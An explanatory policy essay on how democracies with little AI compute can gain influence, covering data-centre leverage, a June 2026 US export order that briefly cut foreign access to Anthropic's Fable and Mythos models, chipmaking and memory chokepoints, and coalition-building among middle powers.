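The government could also abuse the rules for slowing AI down. AI Futures Project prefers to have independent assessors estimate how much risk each developer is taking and the government set a maximum, if this is done well. But it warns that a hostile government could use these judgements to punish a company it disliked. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that easy to imagine. A rule that every developer must use 70 percent of its compute to serve customers would be cruder but much harder to apply unfairly, since auditors could check the percentage.

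Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, so that safety would not depend entirely on one federal administration. The Toda Peace Institute would go further and have the most dangerous systems certified or restricted by a body that works with the United Nations and has more legitimacy than any one coalition. Such a body might notice abuses that a national regulator had reason to hide. But it would need permission to inspect data centres in the United States, and a president who was misusing them would be unlikely to give it.

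## What can democracies with little compute achieve?

Most democracies host very little advanced compute. The EU has less than 5 percent of the world's total, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. These countries can still influence how others develop and use AI, mostly through chipmaking machines, memory chips, large markets and people who can test models. Hosting data centres brings them tax revenue and some power over the operators, but does not guarantee access to American models, which the US government cut off for foreigners for 18 days in June 2026.

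### Is compute like oil?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country that hosts data centres can tax, inspect and regulate them, and that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give it influence like that of an OPEC member. A small shortage of oil had a large effect in 1973, when Arab producers cut their output and the price roughly quadrupled within months.

But the governments that cut production in 1973 controlled the oil, whereas American companies own most of the chips in other democracies' data centres. These companies can refuse a customer without asking the host government. In 2021, Amazon shut down the infrastructure and accounts of NSO, an Israeli spyware company, after an investigation by Amnesty International (Baker Institute, 2025). A government that wanted to sell compute as OPEC members sell oil would need its own chips. According to Marks in *The Landlord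 Question*, Saudi Arabia is considering something similar, an exchange that would help it influence the long-term cost of compute.

A democracy would also need legal grounds to shut down a data centre. It can close a site that breaks safety rules, but it usually can't close a lawful business just to put pressure on another country. To do that, it would probably need emergency powers or a new law, and the owner could sue for compensation. Some data centres agree to use less electricity when the grid is short of power, in return for being connected to the grid sooner. A court might well object if officials used that agreement to win a trade dispute.

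The United States also has authority over the chips in a host country. Its remote-access rule of November 2026 binds data centre operators abroad, and under it Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A host that switched off American companies' chips could expect at least as strong a response.

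If a host country switched off 5 percent of the world's compute, cloud companies could move much of the work elsewhere. Another site could start answering users' questions within minutes if it had spare chips and a copy of the model. A training run could restart from the last saved weights once the developer found another large cluster.

Moving the work would not replace the lost chips, so prices would rise for a while. But if the world's compute doubles every nine months, as sales of new capacity do, it grows by 5 percent about every three weeks. Total compute would soon return to its old level, though it would remain lower than it would have been without the shutdown. The shutdown would hurt most if one developer had its main cluster in that country. After a shutdown, few companies would build there again.

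The same growth makes a small share of the world's compute hard to keep. The EU plans up to five "Gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. If these were Nvidia B200s, the five sites would have about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, almost 6 percent of the world's total in April 2026. If the sites took three years to open and the world's total kept doubling every nine months, the same chips would make up less than half a percent. Newer chips would raise that share, but probably not back to 6 percent.

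Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* concludes that many governments eager for compute are not on track to use it well. They might still want data centres for the tax revenue, or to keep hospital records in the country. Hosting a data centre gives a government real power over what happens at the site, but only weak leverage over the US government or a large AI company.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

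In June 2026, Anthropic released its newest model to the general public as Fable 5 and, with some safeguards against misuse removed, to selected customers as Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both versions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could ensure compliance only by disabling both versions for everyone.

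The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted American officials. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreigners than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called a "Radical Left AI company".

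The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited two legal provisions. One concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to citizens of every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

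Neither provision is likely to apply to someone who only sends questions to a model. Under the export regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users receive answers and never see the weights or source code. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the regulations exempt the finished, machine-readable form of ordinary software from this rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

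In a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the department for its evidence and for the conditions under which it would restore access. A company sued on 23 June. In July, the head of BIS told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An ally might therefore have had no warning, even if the State Department had promised it access.

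On 26 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable in place. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and that Anthropic said Fable would return worldwide the next day. The department can withdraw access again.

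The order probably did little economic damage abroad. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) points out that the models were only days old, so European companies had hardly begun to depend on them. Anthropic's older models remained available. If the order had covered those too, or lasted a year, many foreign businesses would have had to rebuild software that relied on them.

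The political effects were larger. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost access, and the EU had to negotiate with the White House instead of with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). At the G7 summit that week, French president Emmanuel Macron warned about "non-cooperation between democracies", the Grenada Chronicle reports. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before its release, but the order treated British citizens like other foreigners.

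### Would more data centres have helped?

The order restricted access to a model based on users' nationality, so the location of the chips made no difference. If Anthropic had run Fable in a French data centre, it would still have had to deny French citizens access. France could have threatened to close the data centre, but that would also have cut off its own citizens from Anthropic's other models.

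The Decoder reports that European experts agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted Europe to build its own models, and others wanted to secure access to American ones through contracts tied to data centres. A contract could help if an American company wanted to raise its prices or favour other customers, but it could not oblige the company to disobey an American export order.

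Domestic compute would be more useful as a backup. A government could keep open-weight models ready on chips that it owned or had a legal right to use in an emergency. A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, and 1 percent of them could run about 60 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3, at eight chips each. Kimi K3 would be several months behind the best American models, and because it is Chinese, officials would have to check it carefully before using it on sensitive systems. But it could help a water company without access to an American model find flaws in its network.

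### Other sources of influence

The Netherlands and South Korea can do much more to slow a rival's progress than a country with a few data centres can, because China can't yet replace ASML's best machines or South Korea's fast memory.

The Netherlands and South Korea could also bargain with the United States, which needs the same machines and memory for its own chips. But Dutch and Korean companies would lose sales if their governments withheld these products, and ASML relies on American technology that the United States could withhold in return. The two countries therefore have the most influence in negotiations where neither side wants to carry out its threats.

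The EU's power to oversee AI comes from its large market, not from data centres. It can keep unsafe models out of that market, but it can't make a foreign government give Europeans access to a good model. In June, Washington denied Europeans a model they wanted, and the EU's oversight powers didn't help them get it.

Britain's influence comes from the AI Security Institute's ability to test models. Developers give the institute early access partly because its staff find problems the developers miss. It can also warn defenders with results like those for Kimi K3. But it can't block a release, and it depends on developers' cooperation. The government is considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

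| Who | Source of influence | Mechanisms it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Chipmaking machines | Denial and bargaining power | Chip factories keep the machines they already have |
| South Korea | Fast memory | Denial and bargaining power | Its own companies would lose sales |
| EU | A large market | Oversight and bargaining power | A developer or its government can withhold a model |
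| UK | Skilled testers | Oversight and lead time | Developers can refuse access |
| A small host | Data centres on its soil | Oversight of the site and a little bargaining power | Owners can move the work |

### How to attract data centres

A country that still wants to host more compute should mainly try to get data centres running sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their financial model to estimate how much several changes would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the United States.

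| Change | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is so costly because a data centre of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Electricity usually costs less than 10 percent of revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the model's assumptions are open to dispute, and its results depend even more on demand than on speed. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the data centre's value, while a year's delay removes about 5.5 percent.

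In one ranking of ten countries, India would rise from fifth to second if it could build data centers a year faster. It has instead offered foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a single 100-megawatt site. Faster approval might attract as much investment and leave the government with more tax revenue.

Grid connections are the usual cause of delay. Companies often request connections in several places and then build in only one, so serious projects have to wait behind ones that will never be built. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of requests when they have to pay. Governments can also prepare sites in advance. France has identified twelve where it has already dealt with land permits, and four near power stations that could connect almost immediately.

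Data centres that can briefly reduce their demand are easier to connect to the grid, because it has spare capacity most of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could add about 110 gigawatts of data centres if they used less grid power 1 percent of the time. Operators could use batteries during those hours or move some work to another region. This flexibility would also make it easier to move work away from a host that threatened to shut them down.

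A government that can speed up approval of a data center can ask for inspection rights or emergency access to some of the chips in return. It should agree these terms before the company builds, because afterwards the company can't move the building but can still install its next generation of chips, the most expensive part, in another country. A country with slow approvals has little to trade, and adding many conditions could make it even less attractive to companies.

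### Could democracies form a coalition?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to approve each other's AI investments faster, recognise each other's safety tests and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. Countries with strong testing institutes would do safety research together. Participating countries that met shared security standards could also get preferential access to chips. President Biden's AI diffusion rule would have sorted countries into tiers of chip access, but the United States never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think an arrangement that the United States negotiated with its allies would last longer than one it imposed.

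Amodei would also have members produce enough cyberdefences, drones and classified compute to protect one another, and share what their intelligence agencies learn by using AI. This would help small countries that could not afford such defences alone, but it would make their security depend more on American AI.

Common rules could help hosts even without a military alliance. If Finland required an inspection and Canada did not, a developer might choose Canada. If both required it, neither would lose business to the other. Enough countries with attractive sites would need to join the agreement, since a developer could still build in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

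However, coalition members would have different interests. The Netherlands wants to sell machines, Germany wants affordable AI for its factories, and the United States wants to stay ahead. CNAS (2025) wrote that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have "critical leverage" over the rules for its use. This gives the United States a good reason to build data centres abroad, but its allies should be careful about relying on them.

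Countries also disagree about how closely to work with China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The State Department says a country can't be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it takes a substantial part in rival initiatives, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Kazakhstan is not a democracy, but democracies that trade heavily with China may face the same choice.

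The June order gave allies another reason to hesitate, but Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica while the order was still in force. A.J. Bhadelia said governments were deciding to work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't", which would benefit his company, the Canadian AI developer Cohere.

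Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that allies have reason to worry, but argue that American technology and money remain indispensable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but argues that together they can keep some freedom to choose. In October 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models in a statement led by Norway and Finland. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it, but Britain did not. Chatham House thinks the statement could be a promising start, though it is only a call to action.

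These countries don't need Washington's consent to share testers or agree on what developers must report to them, but they do need it for reliable access to the best American models. Allies could ask the United States for advance notice of any restriction, written reasons, and an exemption for their cybersecurity agencies. The Netherlands and South Korea have the most to offer in exchange, but they would need to reach an agreement before a crisis. A halt in shipments of chipmaking machines or memory chips would take months to affect American developers, whereas the June order cut off foreign users the same evening.
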